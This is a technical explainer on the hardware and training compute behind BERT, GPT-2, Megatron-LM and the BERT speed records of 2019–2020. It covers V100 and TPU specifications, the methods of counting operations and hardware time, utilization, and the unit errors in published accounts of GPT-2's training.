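# How BERT, GPT-2, Megatron-LM and GPT-3 Were Trained: V100 Clusters and the Compute Record, 2018 to 2020

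## V100 clusters and how training compute is counted

Nvidia introduced the V100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centers, in 2017. Between 2018 and 2020 it was the main chip used outside Google to train large language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing or upcoming tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that start out random. Training runs text through the network in batches and, after each batch, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions.

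Parameter counts grew about five-hundredfold between BERT in 2018 and GPT-3 in 2020. *An Overview on Language Models* (2023), a survey, puts the larger version of Google's BERT at 340 million parameters, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at 1.5 billion and Nvidia's Megatron-LM (2019) at 8.3 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Brown, Mann and colleagues, presented OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Megatron-LM and GPT-3 were originally trained on V100s, while BERT and GPT-2 were originally trained on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips.

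Researchers compare such models by their training compute, the total arithmetic used to train them. Developers often leave this total out of their papers, so outsiders have to estimate it, either from the size of the model and its training data or from the machines used and how long they ran.

### The chip and the server

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and the V100 has 640 circuits built for it, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. Nvidia's data sheet (2019) rates the standard server version at 125 trillion operations per second (125 TFLOP/s) on the Tensor Cores, which multiply 16-bit numbers, and at 15.7 TFLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. But 16-bit numbers are less precise, so small corrections to a parameter can be lost to rounding. Mixed-precision training avoids this by running the matrix multiplications on 16-bit numbers and applying the corrections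 to a 32-bit master copy of the parameters. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) also used loss scaling in *Megatron-LM*. This multiplies the error signal by a large factor before it passes back through the network, so that its smallest values don't round to zero, and divides the factor out afterwards.

Nvidia sold the V100 in several versions, and "V100 peak" can mean anything from 112 to about 131 TFLOP/s.

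| Version | 16-bit matrix peak | Memory | Link to other chips | Power limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 PCIe | 112 TFLOP/s | 16 or 32 GB | 32 GB/s | 250 W |
| V100 SXM2 | 125 TFLOP/s | 16 or 32 GB | 300 GB/s | 300 W |
| V100S PCIe | 130 TFLOP/s | 32 GB | 32 GB/s | 250 W |
| V100 in a DGX-2H server | about 131 TFLOP/s | 32 GB | 300 GB/s | 450 W |

Large models required many GPUs because they did not fit in one GPU's memory, even if developers could wait for a single GPU to finish the training. During training, a GPU has to hold the parameters, the optimizer's running averages for each parameter, and the activations, which are intermediate results used again to compute corrections to the parameters. Shoeybi and colleagues could fit a model of 1.2 billion parameters on one 32 GB V100. GPT-3's parameters alone take up 350 GB at two bytes each.

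Developers divide the work among GPUs in two main ways. In data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and processes different text, and the groups combine their corrections to the model's weights once per batch. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs split the matrices inside each layer and exchange partial results several times per layer, which is practical only over very fast links.

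The DGX-2H, a server Nvidia announced in 2018, shows how such links are laid out. According to Nvidia's *DGX-2/2H System User Guide* (2020), it holds 16 V100s with 512 GB of GPU memory in total, and twelve switch chips connect every GPU to every other. The switches carry 2.4 TB/s between one half of the GPUs and the other, enough for eight GPUs to send at their full 300 GB/s at once. Traffic to other servers leaves through eight adapters for InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. The adapters carry about 100 GB/s in total, so when all 16 GPUs send at once, each gets roughly 6 GB/s, a few percent of its bandwidth inside the server. Shoeybi and colleagues trained Megatron-LM on 32 of these servers, which held 512 GPUs.

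Nvidia raised the power limit per GPU by almost 30 percent in the DGX-2H, for 5 percent more speed than the ordinary DGX-2. The DGX-2H data sheet (Nvidia, 2018) lists 450 watts per GPU and 2.1 PFLOP/s (quadrillion operations per second) for the whole server. The ordinary DGX-2 ran its GPUs at 350 watts and reached 2 PFLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's DGX-2, the 'World's Largest GPU,' Just Got Faster*.

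### Units of work and units of speed

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP is a unit of work and FLOP/s is a unit of speed, but "FLOPS" is often used for both. Peak ratings count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, even though the hardware performs the pair as a single instruction. Some software tools count the pair as one, so mixing the two conventions causes a factor-of-two error. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, recommends counting two.

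Compute totals for large models run to twenty or more digits, so OpenAI's papers of the period often used the petaflop/s-day, the work a machine does in one day at one PFLOP/s. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) gives its value as 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Epoch AI's guide rounds this up to 10^20, which is fine for rough comparisons but adds 16 percent to a conversion to FLOP.

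Papers that describe the hardware more often report compute in GPU-days. A GPU-day is one GPU running for one day, so four GPUs running for five days use 20 GPU-days. The amount of arithmetic in a GPU-day depends on the chip, and newer chips do far more. A V100 running at its full 125 TFLOP/s would perform 1.08 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, an eighth of a petaflop/s-day, but no training run sustains that rate. Utilization is the achieved speed divided by the theoretical peak. At 30 percent utilization, a petaflop/s-day takes about 27 V100-days.

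### The operation-counting method

The standard way to estimate training compute from a model's description is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. The 6 comes from counting what happens to a single parameter when a single token passes through.

A layer that turns three input numbers into two outputs has six parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. To compute the outputs, the GPU multiplies each parameter by its input and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or twelve in all. This computation is called the forward pass, and for a whole network with N parameters it takes 2N operations per token.

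The backward pass works out how each parameter should change. In every layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which determines their corrections, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs. Those inputs are the outputs of the layer below, so the second result is used to calculate that layer's corrections. Each calculation takes about as many multiplications and additions as the forward pass, which is twelve in the small layer. The backward pass therefore takes 4N operations per token, and the forward and backward passes together take 6N. *CWM* (2025), the technical report of a code-writing model, derives the figure in the same way. Applying the corrections also takes some computation, but the GPU does this only once per batch of many thousands of tokens, and the formula leaves it out.

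D is the number of tokens processed, so a data set that the model goes through four times counts four times. Using the size of the data set by mistake can give too low a number.

The formula also leaves out some computation. The largest omission is attention, the step in which each token's representation draws on those of other tokens. This computation grows with the length of the passage rather than with the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues show that its ratio to the main term is the passage length divided by twelve times the model's width (the count of numbers that represent each token inside the network). GPT-3 has a width of 12,288 and reads passages of 2,048 tokens, so the omission is about 1.4 percent. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses a formula that does not halve the attention term for models in which tokens attend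 only to earlier ones, which raises the figure to 2.8 percent, still too small to matter for GPT-3.

Embeddings can matter more, especially in small models. The input embedding is a table that converts each token into a list of numbers, and looking up a row takes no arithmetic. The output step does take arithmetic, because the network multiplies by a table of the same size to score every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left both tables out of N. For a model of GPT-3's width with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the output table is well under 1 percent of 175 billion parameters. A 12-layer network of width 768 with the same vocabulary has 39 million parameters in the table and about 85 million others, so leaving the table out misses nearly a third of the matrix arithmetic. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) cites work by Porian and colleagues showing that the omission systematically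 biases estimates for small models.

### The hardware-time method

The other estimate starts from the machines:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Estimating training compute from hardware use requires the number and type of chips, how long they ran, the number format and the utilization, but no details of the model's architecture or data. The format matters a great deal on a V100, whose peak speed is eight times as high in 16-bit as in 32-bit. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the rulebook for the group's database, gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model that trained for a week on one V100. Its developers did not report the arithmetic precision or whether they used the Tensor Cores, and Epoch AI estimates that this missing information alone could change the result by a factor of four.

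Utilization is the input that papers most often omit. It falls far below 100 percent partly because GPUs spend time waiting for data. The V100 reads 900 GB per second from its own memory, so it must perform about 139 operations per byte fetched to sustain 125 TFLOP/s. Large matrix multiplications can do this because they use each number many times. Other steps in a network do only a few operations per number, which leaves the Tensor Cores idle. GPUs also lose time waiting for each other, especially across the slower links between servers.

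Epoch AI's guide suggests assuming that large language models train at 30 percent of peak speed. Shoeybi and colleagues measured 39 TFLOP/s on a single GPU in a DGX-2H, which is 30 percent of its peak, but *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives 24.6 TFLOP/s for GPT-3, or about 20 percent. The guide lists GPT-3 at 25 percent, apparently a misreading of 24.6 TFLOP/s as a percentage. Assuming 30 percent for a run that achieved 20 overstates its compute by half, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when the model's size and data are known.

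Hardware time may be the only basis for estimating a model's training compute. OpenAI disclosed that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train. Epoch AI multiplies this by 86,400 seconds per day, 125 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 0.3 to get 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The 125 TFLOP/s rate is for 16-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI assumes OpenAI used because of the year and because OpenAI is a large company.

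### Model and hardware utilization

Two developers can time the same run and report different utilizations, depending on whether they count arithmetic that the GPUs repeat. GPUs often repeat some arithmetic to save memory. The activations from the forward pass take up a lot of memory until the backward pass has used them, so developers commonly save only a few and recompute the others when the backward pass reaches them. This is called activation checkpointing. Shoeybi and colleagues saved activations after every layer of their network and recomputed the rest.

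*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) defines two measures of utilization. Model FLOP utilization counts only the operations required for one forward and one backward pass, regardless of how the software implements them. Hardware FLOP utilization counts every operation the GPU performs, including repeated ones. If the GPU recomputes all the activations, it runs the forward pass a second time and does 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. A run with a model utilization of 30 percent then has a hardware utilization of 40 percent. Using model utilization in the hardware-time formula gives a total comparable with 6ND, while using hardware utilization gives a total that is a third higher.

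The paper also measured how much time recomputation adds. On Nvidia's later A100 chips, one layer of a model with 22 billion parameters took 19.6 milliseconds without recomputation and 27.2 with it, an increase of 39 percent. Recomputing only the parts that take little arithmetic to calculate but a lot of memory to store removed most of that increase. At GPT-3's size, this saved 70 percent of the activation memory for 2.7 percent more arithmetic, and utilization was 51.4 percent excluding recomputation and 52.8 percent including it. The technique arrived after the V100 years, so it is worth checking whether a speed published in 2019 or 2020 counts recomputation.

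Counters built into newer GPUs provide a third measure. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes one based on Tensor Core activity, which includes recomputation and operations on the zeros that software adds to pad a matrix to a convenient size. Developers still report model utilization, however, and the figures can be low. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 percent on Nvidia's B300 chips during steady training, and 18 percent when the warm-up after restarts is averaged in.

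### One run counted both ways

Suppose a laboratory trains a model of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, using 16 V100s with a peak of 125 TFLOP/s each. Counting operations gives

6 × 10^9 × (20 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP,

or about 1.4 petaflop/s-days. The laboratory also reports that the run took 200,000 seconds, a little over 2.3 days, at a model utilization of 30 percent. Counting hardware time gives

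16 × 200,000 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

The two methods use different facts about the run, so their agreement is some evidence that the facts are right. If the laboratory had not published its utilization, a reader could calculate the 30 percent by dividing the operation count by 4 × 10^20 FLOP, the total the chips would have done at peak.

The same division can reveal problems. If the laboratory had reported ten days, the implied utilization would be 7 percent, which is suspiciously low. The run may have used 32-bit arithmetic, or the hardware may have sat idle for long periods, and this calculation can't distinguish between the two. Measured against the V100's 32-bit peak of 15.7 TFLOP/s, ten days would imply 55 percent utilization, which is high but possible. A reported time of twelve hours would imply 139 percent utilization, so at least one of the published numbers would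 have to be wrong.

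## 2018 to early 2019: BERT and GPT-2 were first trained on Google TPUs

Google published enough about BERT for outsiders to estimate its training compute by both methods. OpenAI's GPT-2 paper omits almost every input to either formula. What is known about the model's hardware comes from a tweet, a Reddit thread and a few later accounts, which suggest that GPT-2 was also trained on TPUs.

### BERT on 16 Cloud TPUs

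To train BERT, software selects 15 percent of the tokens in a passage and hides most of them, and the network predicts the originals from the words on both sides. Jacob Devlin, Ming-Wei Chang, Kenton Lee and Kristina Toutanova of Google introduced the model in *BERT* (2018). According to the paper's appendix, they trained BERT-Large, which has 340 million parameters, on 16 Cloud TPUs (64 chips) and BERT-Base, which has 110 million, on 4 (16 chips). Each run took four days.

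A Cloud TPU, the device Google rented out, was a board with four chips. Each chip had two cores; *RealFormer* (2020), which covers later BERT experiments, equates 128 cores with 64 chips. A pod is a much larger machine in which a fast network links many boards, and a slice is part of a pod. In lecture slides, Devlin describes BERT's hardware as a "4x4 or 8x8 TPU slice", which again comes to 16 or 64 chips.

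People mixed up these units almost at once. Dettmers (2018), in a blog post from the month BERT appeared, called BERT-Base's four devices four pods. *Demystifying BERT* (2021) lists 16 pods for BERT-Large. Both still arrive at the right number of chips, but a reader who took "16 pods" literally would imagine a far bigger machine.

For BERT, D includes even the 85 percent of tokens that the network did not have to predict. Devlin and colleagues trained for a million steps, with 256 passages of 512 tokens in each batch, or 131,072 tokens. There is a catch, because they saved time by using passages of only 128 tokens for the first 90 percent of the steps. If those batches had also held 256 passages, the total would be about two-thirds lower. But Devlin's slides give 1,024 passages per batch at the shorter length, which keeps the batch at 131,072. The total is then 131 billion tokens, in line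 with the appendix's figure of roughly 40 passes over 3.3 billion words. For BERT-Large this gives

6 × (3.4 × 10^8) × (1.31 × 10^11) = 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP,

or about 3.1 petaflop/s-days.

The hardware-time method requires a peak speed, but the appendix does not name the TPU generation, and later accounts disagree about it. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, list BERT-Base under the second generation (v2). *Multi-node Bert-pretraining* (2020) lists BERT-Large on 64 third-generation (v3) chips. Google rated a v2 board at 180 TFLOP/s, which the forum user bit_user noted is 45 per chip, in *Google Now Offering Pods With 1,000 Cloud TPUs to the Public*. Google rates a v3 chip at 123 TFLOP/s. Over four days, 64 v2 chips at peak would perform 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP, so BERT-Large's operation count implies a utilization of 27 percent on v2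 chips, compared with 10 percent on v3. For BERT-Base, the figures are 35 and 13 percent. Utilization of 10 percent is possible, but v2 is the better guess.

### Why Google used its own chips

Google had used TPUs internally since 2015, but its researchers still trained the Transformer, the 2017 network design on which both BERT and GPT-2 build, on Nvidia GPUs. They used eight P100s, the predecessor of the V100. According to Strubell and colleagues, training took 12 hours for the base model and three and a half days for the big one.

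Devlin and Chang (2018), in *Open Sourcing BERT*, called Cloud TPUs the missing piece that made the method work so well, because they gave the team the freedom to "quickly experiment, debug, and tweak our models". A full training run took four days, so the team had reason to try many variants before committing to one, and Google could supply the machines to do so. The team also wrote BERT in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, which ran on TPUs.

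Dettmers asked at the time whether this meant that only Google could train such a model. The post argued that TPUs are built to multiply matrices, and that the slowest part of that work is fetching the numbers from memory. By that reasoning, peak arithmetic speed is a poor way to compare a TPU with a GPU. Other groups soon answered the question by training BERT on V100s.

Those later runs are one reason people associate the original BERT with Nvidia hardware. Strubell and colleagues list BERT twice in their table of training costs, once on Google's TPUs and once on Nvidia's 64 V100s. Google had not published the TPU's power draw, so the table's power and carbon figures for BERT cover only Nvidia's run.

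"Training" can mean either pre-training, which creates the model, or fine-tuning, which adjusts the finished model for a particular task. The four days on 64 chips were for pre-training, which Devlin and Chang expected most researchers would never need to repeat. When they wrote in the announcement that anyone could train a question-answering system in about 30 minutes on one Cloud TPU or a few hours on one GPU, they meant fine-tuning.

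### The evidence on GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. The company withheld the trained model over concerns about malicious use and released a much smaller one. The accompanying paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), describes four models, the largest with 1,542 million parameters. It gives the batch size (512 passages), the passage length (1,024 tokens) and the size of the data set (40 GB of text), but not the hardware, the training time or the number of training steps.

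The paper's only clue about the training hardware is in the acknowledgments, where Radford and colleagues thank a list of "Googlers" for help with "training infrastructure". That places the run on Google's computers but does not prove that OpenAI used TPUs, because Google's cloud also rented out V100s.

That February, the machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity wrote in a tweet, preserved in the Hacker News thread *Ask HN* started by sharemywin, that OpenAI had used 256 of Google's Cloud TPU v3 devices. Merity had found no training duration, but calculated that the hardware would cost $2,048 an hour at $8 per device. The tweet also noted that outsiders could rent v3 devices only one at a time, so OpenAI had probably received special access. The thanks to Google's staff are consistent with that guess.

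The same thread quotes a correction from a Reddit discussion of GPT-2. The commenter thanks someone, who had evidently supplied the details, concludes that the machine was "32 TPUv3s, to be more precise", and calculates that a week's use would cost about $43,000 at list price. Strubell and colleagues probably drew on the same exchange a few months later. They report 32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, and their footnote gives the source as "Via the authors on Reddit".

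That footnote is the closest thing to a confirmation from OpenAI. It is secondhand, but the academics who wrote it did so within months of the training and attribute the figures to GPT-2's developers. OpenAI has apparently never confirmed the figures in a formal publication, and the reported duration seems to rest entirely on that exchange between the academics and the developers. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the company's description of the model in its library, lists 256 Cloud TPU v3 cores but calls the duration undisclosed. Hugging Face distributes the model and had no part in training it, so its page is weak evidence for the machine, though it uses the right unit, cores.

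In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Connor Leahy, then a computer science student in Munich posting as ConnorJL, described training a copy of the largest GPT-2 in the spring of 2019. Google lent the hardware through a research program. The final run took around a week, with interruptions, on a v3-512, a TPU slice with 512 cores. Leahy described this as "actually more powerful than the machine OpenAI used". The comparison fits a machine of 256 cores, since 256 whole devices would have been four times the size of Leahy's slice. But Leahy gave no source for the comparison and may have taken it from the same Reddit discussion.

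Leahy also ran out of memory, a problem OpenAI must have solved. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter. In 32-bit numbers, GPT-2's parameters and their averages need about 18.5 GB, but a v3 core has 16 GB of memory. Leahy could not make the model fit even with 16-bit numbers, and switched to Adafactor, an optimizer that needs much less memory. OpenAI may have divided the model among several cores, but Radford and colleagues do not discuss it. Leahy also had to guess at other settings and collected a separate data set, so the replication can't show how much text OpenAI's run processed.

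The most recent statement is from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who wrote in January 2026 that GPT-2 was originally trained on 32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours (quoted in Willison, 2026). The figure appeared in a post about how cheaply a model of GPT-2's quality can now be trained. Karpathy knows many of the people involved, which gives the statement some weight. But Karpathy was working at Tesla when OpenAI trained GPT-2, and the numbers and the unit match those that Strubell and colleagues published in 2019. The statement therefore probably repeats the earlier account and is not independent evidence.

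None of these people mention V100s, but others claim that OpenAI used them. Papernotes' *GPT-2*, for example, gives 256 V100s and a cost of about $43,000. Both numbers come from the TPU account, and someone seems to have changed only the name of the chip. The $43,000 is the price of 32 TPU devices for a week at $8 an hour each. At $2.48 an hour, the highest V100 price in Strubell and colleagues' survey of cloud rates, 256 V100s would cost about $107,000 for a week.

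### 256 cores, 32 devices

Accounts of GPT-2's training give two counts, 256 and 32, and use three units (devices, chips and cores). The counts describe the same machine only if OpenAI had 32 devices with eight cores each, or 256 cores in total. Thirty-two chips would have only 64 cores.

Google charged $8 an hour for an eight-core v3 device, or $1 per core, so the 256-core machine cost $256 an hour at list price. Merity multiplied the number of cores by the price of a device and got $2,048, eight times the actual price. A week's use would cost $43,000 at the correct rate and $344,000 at Merity's.

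Strubell and colleagues made a smaller mistake, as did Karpathy. They call the 32 units chips but price each one at $8 an hour, the rate for a device, so their cost is right and their label is wrong. For BERT-Base, Strubell and colleagues correctly took 16 chips from Google's paper but charged each at $4.50 an hour, the price of a whole v2 device, for an upper estimate of $6,912. The four devices Google used would have cost $1,728. By coincidence, $6,912 is the right list price for BERT-Large, which ran on 16 devices for four days.

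The same confusion inflated an estimate of the training cost of XLNet, a 2019 language model from Carnegie Mellon University and Google. Synced (2019) reported that the entrepreneur Elliot Turner put the cost at $245,000, based on the 512 TPU v3 chips listed in the XLNet paper. That total matches 512 devices at $8 an hour each for 60 hours. But 512 chips make up only 128 devices, which would have cost about $61,000 at the same rate.

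A wrong unit is harder to correct later than a wrong price because it also changes the compute estimate. Multiplying the speed of one chip by the 32 in "32 TPU v3 chips" gives a quarter of the compute of 32 devices, since each device has four chips.

### How much compute GPT-2 used

Thirty-two devices hold 128 chips. At 123 TFLOP/s each, a week (604,800 seconds) at full peak gives

128 × 604,800 × (123 × 10^12) = 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

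If the reported hardware and duration are right, GPT-2's training compute must be well below this total, because no run sustains peak throughput. Utilization of 20 to 40 percent, which includes the 27 percent implied for BERT-Large on v2 chips, gives about 1.9 to 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 22 to 44 petaflop/s-days. That is 7 to 14 times as much as BERT-Large. The peak is slightly uncertain because Google originally rated v3 at 420 TFLOP/s, apparently for a board of four chips. At 105 TFLOP/s per chip, all of these totals would be 15 percent lower.

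The operation-counting method could narrow the range if D, the number of tokens processed, were known, but OpenAI never published it. N is 1.542 billion, so each token takes about 9.3 × 10^9 FLOP. Attention would add about 5 percent for a model of GPT-2's width and passage length. The data set is 40 GB of text, or roughly 10 billion tokens if a token averages four bytes. One pass through it would take only 9 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1 percent of what the machine could do in a week at peak. OpenAI must have gone through the text many times or left most of the machine's capacity unused.

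We can also work backwards from the hardware to the number of tokens. The table shows the results for several interpretations of the hardware, each assuming a one-week run.

| What OpenAI had | Chips | Cores | List price per hour | FLOP in a week at peak | Tokens processed at 20–40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 chips | 32 | 64 | $64 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 51–103 billion |
| 32 devices (256 cores) | 128 | 256 | $256 | 9.5 × 10^21 | 206–411 billion |
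| 256 chips | 256 | 512 | $512 | 1.9 × 10^22 | 412–823 billion |
| 256 devices | 1,024 | 2,048 | $2,048 | 7.6 × 10^22 | 1.6–3.3 trillion |

With 32 devices, OpenAI would have gone through its data about 20 to 40 times. That seems reasonable for the period, since Google went through BERT's data about 40 times. It also fits Radford and colleagues' remark that their models still underfit the data, meaning they had more to learn from it, and that predictions on unseen text were still improving with more training. With 256 devices, OpenAI would have made between 165 and 330 passes, which is hard to believe. The 32-chip reading implies 5 to 10 passes, and nothing in the paper makes that implausible. However, the report of 256 cores and the price of $8 per unit count against this reading.

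So the operation count can't confirm the hardware account, and the hardware account only fixes D to within a factor of two, even if every reported detail is correct. If OpenAI published the number of training steps, anyone could calculate D exactly, because each step processed 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, or 524,288 tokens. With 32 devices at 20 to 40 percent utilization, the number of steps would be between about 390,000 and 790,000.

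## 2019 to 2020: BERT and RoBERTa on V100 clusters

Google released BERT's code in late 2018, and other companies soon trained the same network on V100s. Nvidia and Microsoft competed to train it fastest. Facebook wanted to know how much BERT would improve with more training, and it used far more GPU time than either. All three published enough about their batches for outsiders to calculate utilization, as long as the batch figures and the training time come from the same run.

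### Nvidia's 53-minute run

In August 2019, Nvidia announced that it had trained BERT-Large in 53 minutes on 1,472 V100s in 92 DGX-2H servers. Training on a single DGX-2 with 16 V100s had taken 2.8 days. The cluster was 76 times faster but used about a fifth more GPU time, 54 GPU-days compared with 45.

Scaling efficiency is the gain in speed divided by the increase in the number of GPUs. The cluster had 92 times as many GPUs as the single server and was 76 times as fast, which gives an efficiency of about 83 percent. However, the GPUs in the cluster's DGX-2H servers have a peak speed about 5 percent higher than those in the single DGX-2. Adjusted for that difference, the efficiency is closer to 79 percent.

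Nvidia later cut the time on the same cluster to 47 minutes, or 48 GPU-days. Its post about that record also gave times of 67 minutes on 1,024 GPUs and 236 minutes on 256, with an efficiency of 88 percent between those two sizes. The run on 256 GPUs used 42 GPU-days, fewer than the single DGX-2, even though its servers had to communicate over a network. Faster chips must account for some of that difference, and newer software probably accounts for some too. Comparing the 47-minute run with the old 2.8-day figure would give an efficiency of 93 percent, which is too high for the same reason.

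### Mixed precision, large batches and LAMB

Mixed precision accounts for much of each GPU's speed. In a benchmark with 2021 software, Nvidia trained BERT on one V100 with passages of 128 tokens, processing 224 per second in mixed precision and 50 in 32-bit arithmetic. With passages of 512 tokens, the speeds were 75 and 19 per second. These gains of 4.5 and 3.9 times are about half the eightfold difference in peak speed, because only the matrix multiplications run on the Tensor Cores. The 32-bit master copy of the parameters protects accuracy. In one test in *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), applying corrections directly to 16-bit parameters reduced accuracy by 80 percent in relative terms, while training with a master copy matched the 32-bit result.

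To train BERT-Large in 53 minutes on 1,472 GPUs, Nvidia had to use far fewer steps than Google, each with a much larger batch. Google's recipe takes a million steps, one after another, which would have left 3.2 milliseconds for each. BERT-Large's gradients take up about 680 MB in 16-bit numbers, and a DGX-2H's network adapters need about 7 milliseconds to send that much data once, so faster GPUs alone would not have been enough. Google's batches of 256 to 1,024 passages would also have left hundreds of the GPUs idle.

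A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of how the parameters should change. But with fewer steps, each step has to change them more, so developers raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each change. If the rate is too high, training diverges, meaning the errors grow instead of shrinking. Nvidia's *Pretraining BERT with Layer-wise Adaptive Learning Rates* explains that some layers become unstable before others. Adam applies one learning rate to the whole network, so the least stable layer limits how high the rate can be for every layer.

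You, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning*, introduced an optimizer called LAMB that adjusts the size of the change layer by layer. It first computes the change that Adam would make to a layer, and then rescales it:

change = learning rate × (‖w‖ / ‖u‖) × u

where w is the list of the layer's parameters, u is Adam's proposed change, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing by ‖u‖ keeps only the direction of Adam's proposal, and multiplying by ‖w‖ makes the change proportional to the layer's existing parameters. In Nvidia's *BERT PyTorch checkpoint (Large, Pretraining, AMP, LAMB)* (2022), a model the company trained on V100s, the learning rate for the first phase is 0.006. At that rate, one step changes each layer by 0.6 percent of its length.

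Yang You and colleagues tested LAMB on Google's TPUs. They evaluated the models on SQuAD, a question-answering test, using the F1 score, which measures how much a model's answers overlap with the reference answers. Google's published BERT-Large scored 90.4 out of 100. With LAMB and batches of 512 passages, training took a million steps and 83 hours on 16 chips, and the model scored 91.8. With batches of 32,768, training took 15,625 steps and 101 minutes on 1,024 chips, and the model scored 91.5. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, reached only 88.1 with batches of about 16,000, even after tuning.

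Their fastest run began with batches of 65,536 passages of 128 tokens, then switched to batches of 32,768 passages of 512 tokens, the most that would fit in memory. The switch could destabilize training, so You and colleagues raised the learning rate from zero again after it. The run took 8,599 steps and 76 minutes, and the model scored 90.6. AdamW did not give a reasonable result with these batches.

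Nvidia followed this recipe but had to modify LAMB. Its version rescales the corrections for the whole network before LAMB treats each layer separately, and it compensates for Adam's running averages starting at zero. Nvidia found that BERT did not converge as expected without the first change and diverged early without the second.

The same recipe can run on a small machine through gradient accumulation, in which a GPU adds up the corrections from many small batches before applying them. The 16 GPUs in one DGX-2 could therefore also train with batches of 65,536 passages. Nvidia reports that the technique speeds up training by 15 percent.

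### Counting the tokens in Nvidia's run

Nvidia's announcement does not list the number of steps, but it refers readers to a paper for the recipe, evidently the one on LAMB. Nvidia's later post on the optimizer gives 7,038 steps for the first phase and 1,561 for the second, which add up to You and colleagues' 8,599. The number of tokens is therefore

65,536 × 128 × 7,038 = 59.0 billion

in the first phase and

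32,768 × 512 × 1,561 = 26.2 billion

in the second, or 85.2 billion in all. With BERT-Large's 340 million parameters, the operation count is

6 × (3.4 × 10^8) × (8.52 × 10^10) = 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP,

or 2.0 petaflop/s-days. Attention would add about 4 percent.

At the DGX-2H's peak of 131 TFLOP/s per GPU, 1,472 GPUs would perform 6.1 × 10^20 FLOP in 53 minutes, so Nvidia's utilization was about 28 percent. In the 47-minute run it was 32 percent. If the single DGX-2 used the same recipe, its utilization was 36 percent. These figures are close to Epoch AI's default of 30 percent.

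People who set out to reproduce BERT disagreed on how much text it had processed. Nvidia notes that its LAMB runs used twice as many passages as the original BERT, and that You and colleagues do not explain why. The likely reason is that You and colleagues matched a baseline of a million steps with 512 passages per step, while the BERT paper gives 256. But if Google's run processed 131 billion tokens, as Devlin's slides imply, Nvidia's processed about a third fewer.

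### DeepSpeed's 44-minute run

In May 2020, Microsoft's DeepSpeed team, which develops an open-source library for training large models, beat Nvidia's record with fewer GPUs, training BERT-Large in 44 minutes on 1,024 V100s in 64 DGX-2 servers. The run used 31 GPU-days. On a single V100, DeepSpeed's code reached 64 TFLOP/s with passages of 128 tokens (51 percent of peak) and 53 TFLOP/s with passages of 512 (42 percent). It was up to 28 percent faster than Nvidia's version of BERT and up to 62 percent faster than Hugging Face's.

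Much of the gain on each GPU came from moving less data. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) timed one BERT-Large layer on V100s using PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Matrix multiplication accounted for 99.8 percent of the arithmetic but only 61 percent of the time. The rest of the time went to simple steps, such as adding two lists of numbers or rescaling them, whose speed depends mostly on the GPU's memory. If those steps took no time, the layer would run 64 percent faster.

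A GPU normally performs each step with a separate small program, or kernel, which reads its inputs from memory and writes its results back. A fused kernel performs several steps while the numbers are still in the chip's fast memory. DeepSpeed fused many of the small steps in BERT's layers. It also combined three of the matrix multiplications in attention into one larger multiplication, which uses the GPU's circuits better. For some steps that need little computation, DeepSpeed repeated the calculation in the backward pass because this was faster than saving the result and reading it back.

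DeepSpeed also saved memory by rewriting two kinds of steps so that the backward pass needs only their outputs. It could then discard their inputs and fit larger batches on each GPU. It stopped scoring the whole vocabulary for the 85 percent of tokens that BERT did not have to predict, which saved 5.4 percent of the training time. Loading text had taken another 4 percent, and DeepSpeed removed nearly all of that delay by loading text while the processor was idle.

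DeepSpeed's speeds don't seem to count repeated arithmetic. On one GPU it processed 272 passages of 128 tokens per second, so 64 TFLOP/s works out at 1.84 billion operations per token, or six for each of 306 million parameters. That is about how many parameters BERT-Large has outside its embedding tables. Using all 340 million, as the other calculations here do, would make the result about 10 percent higher.

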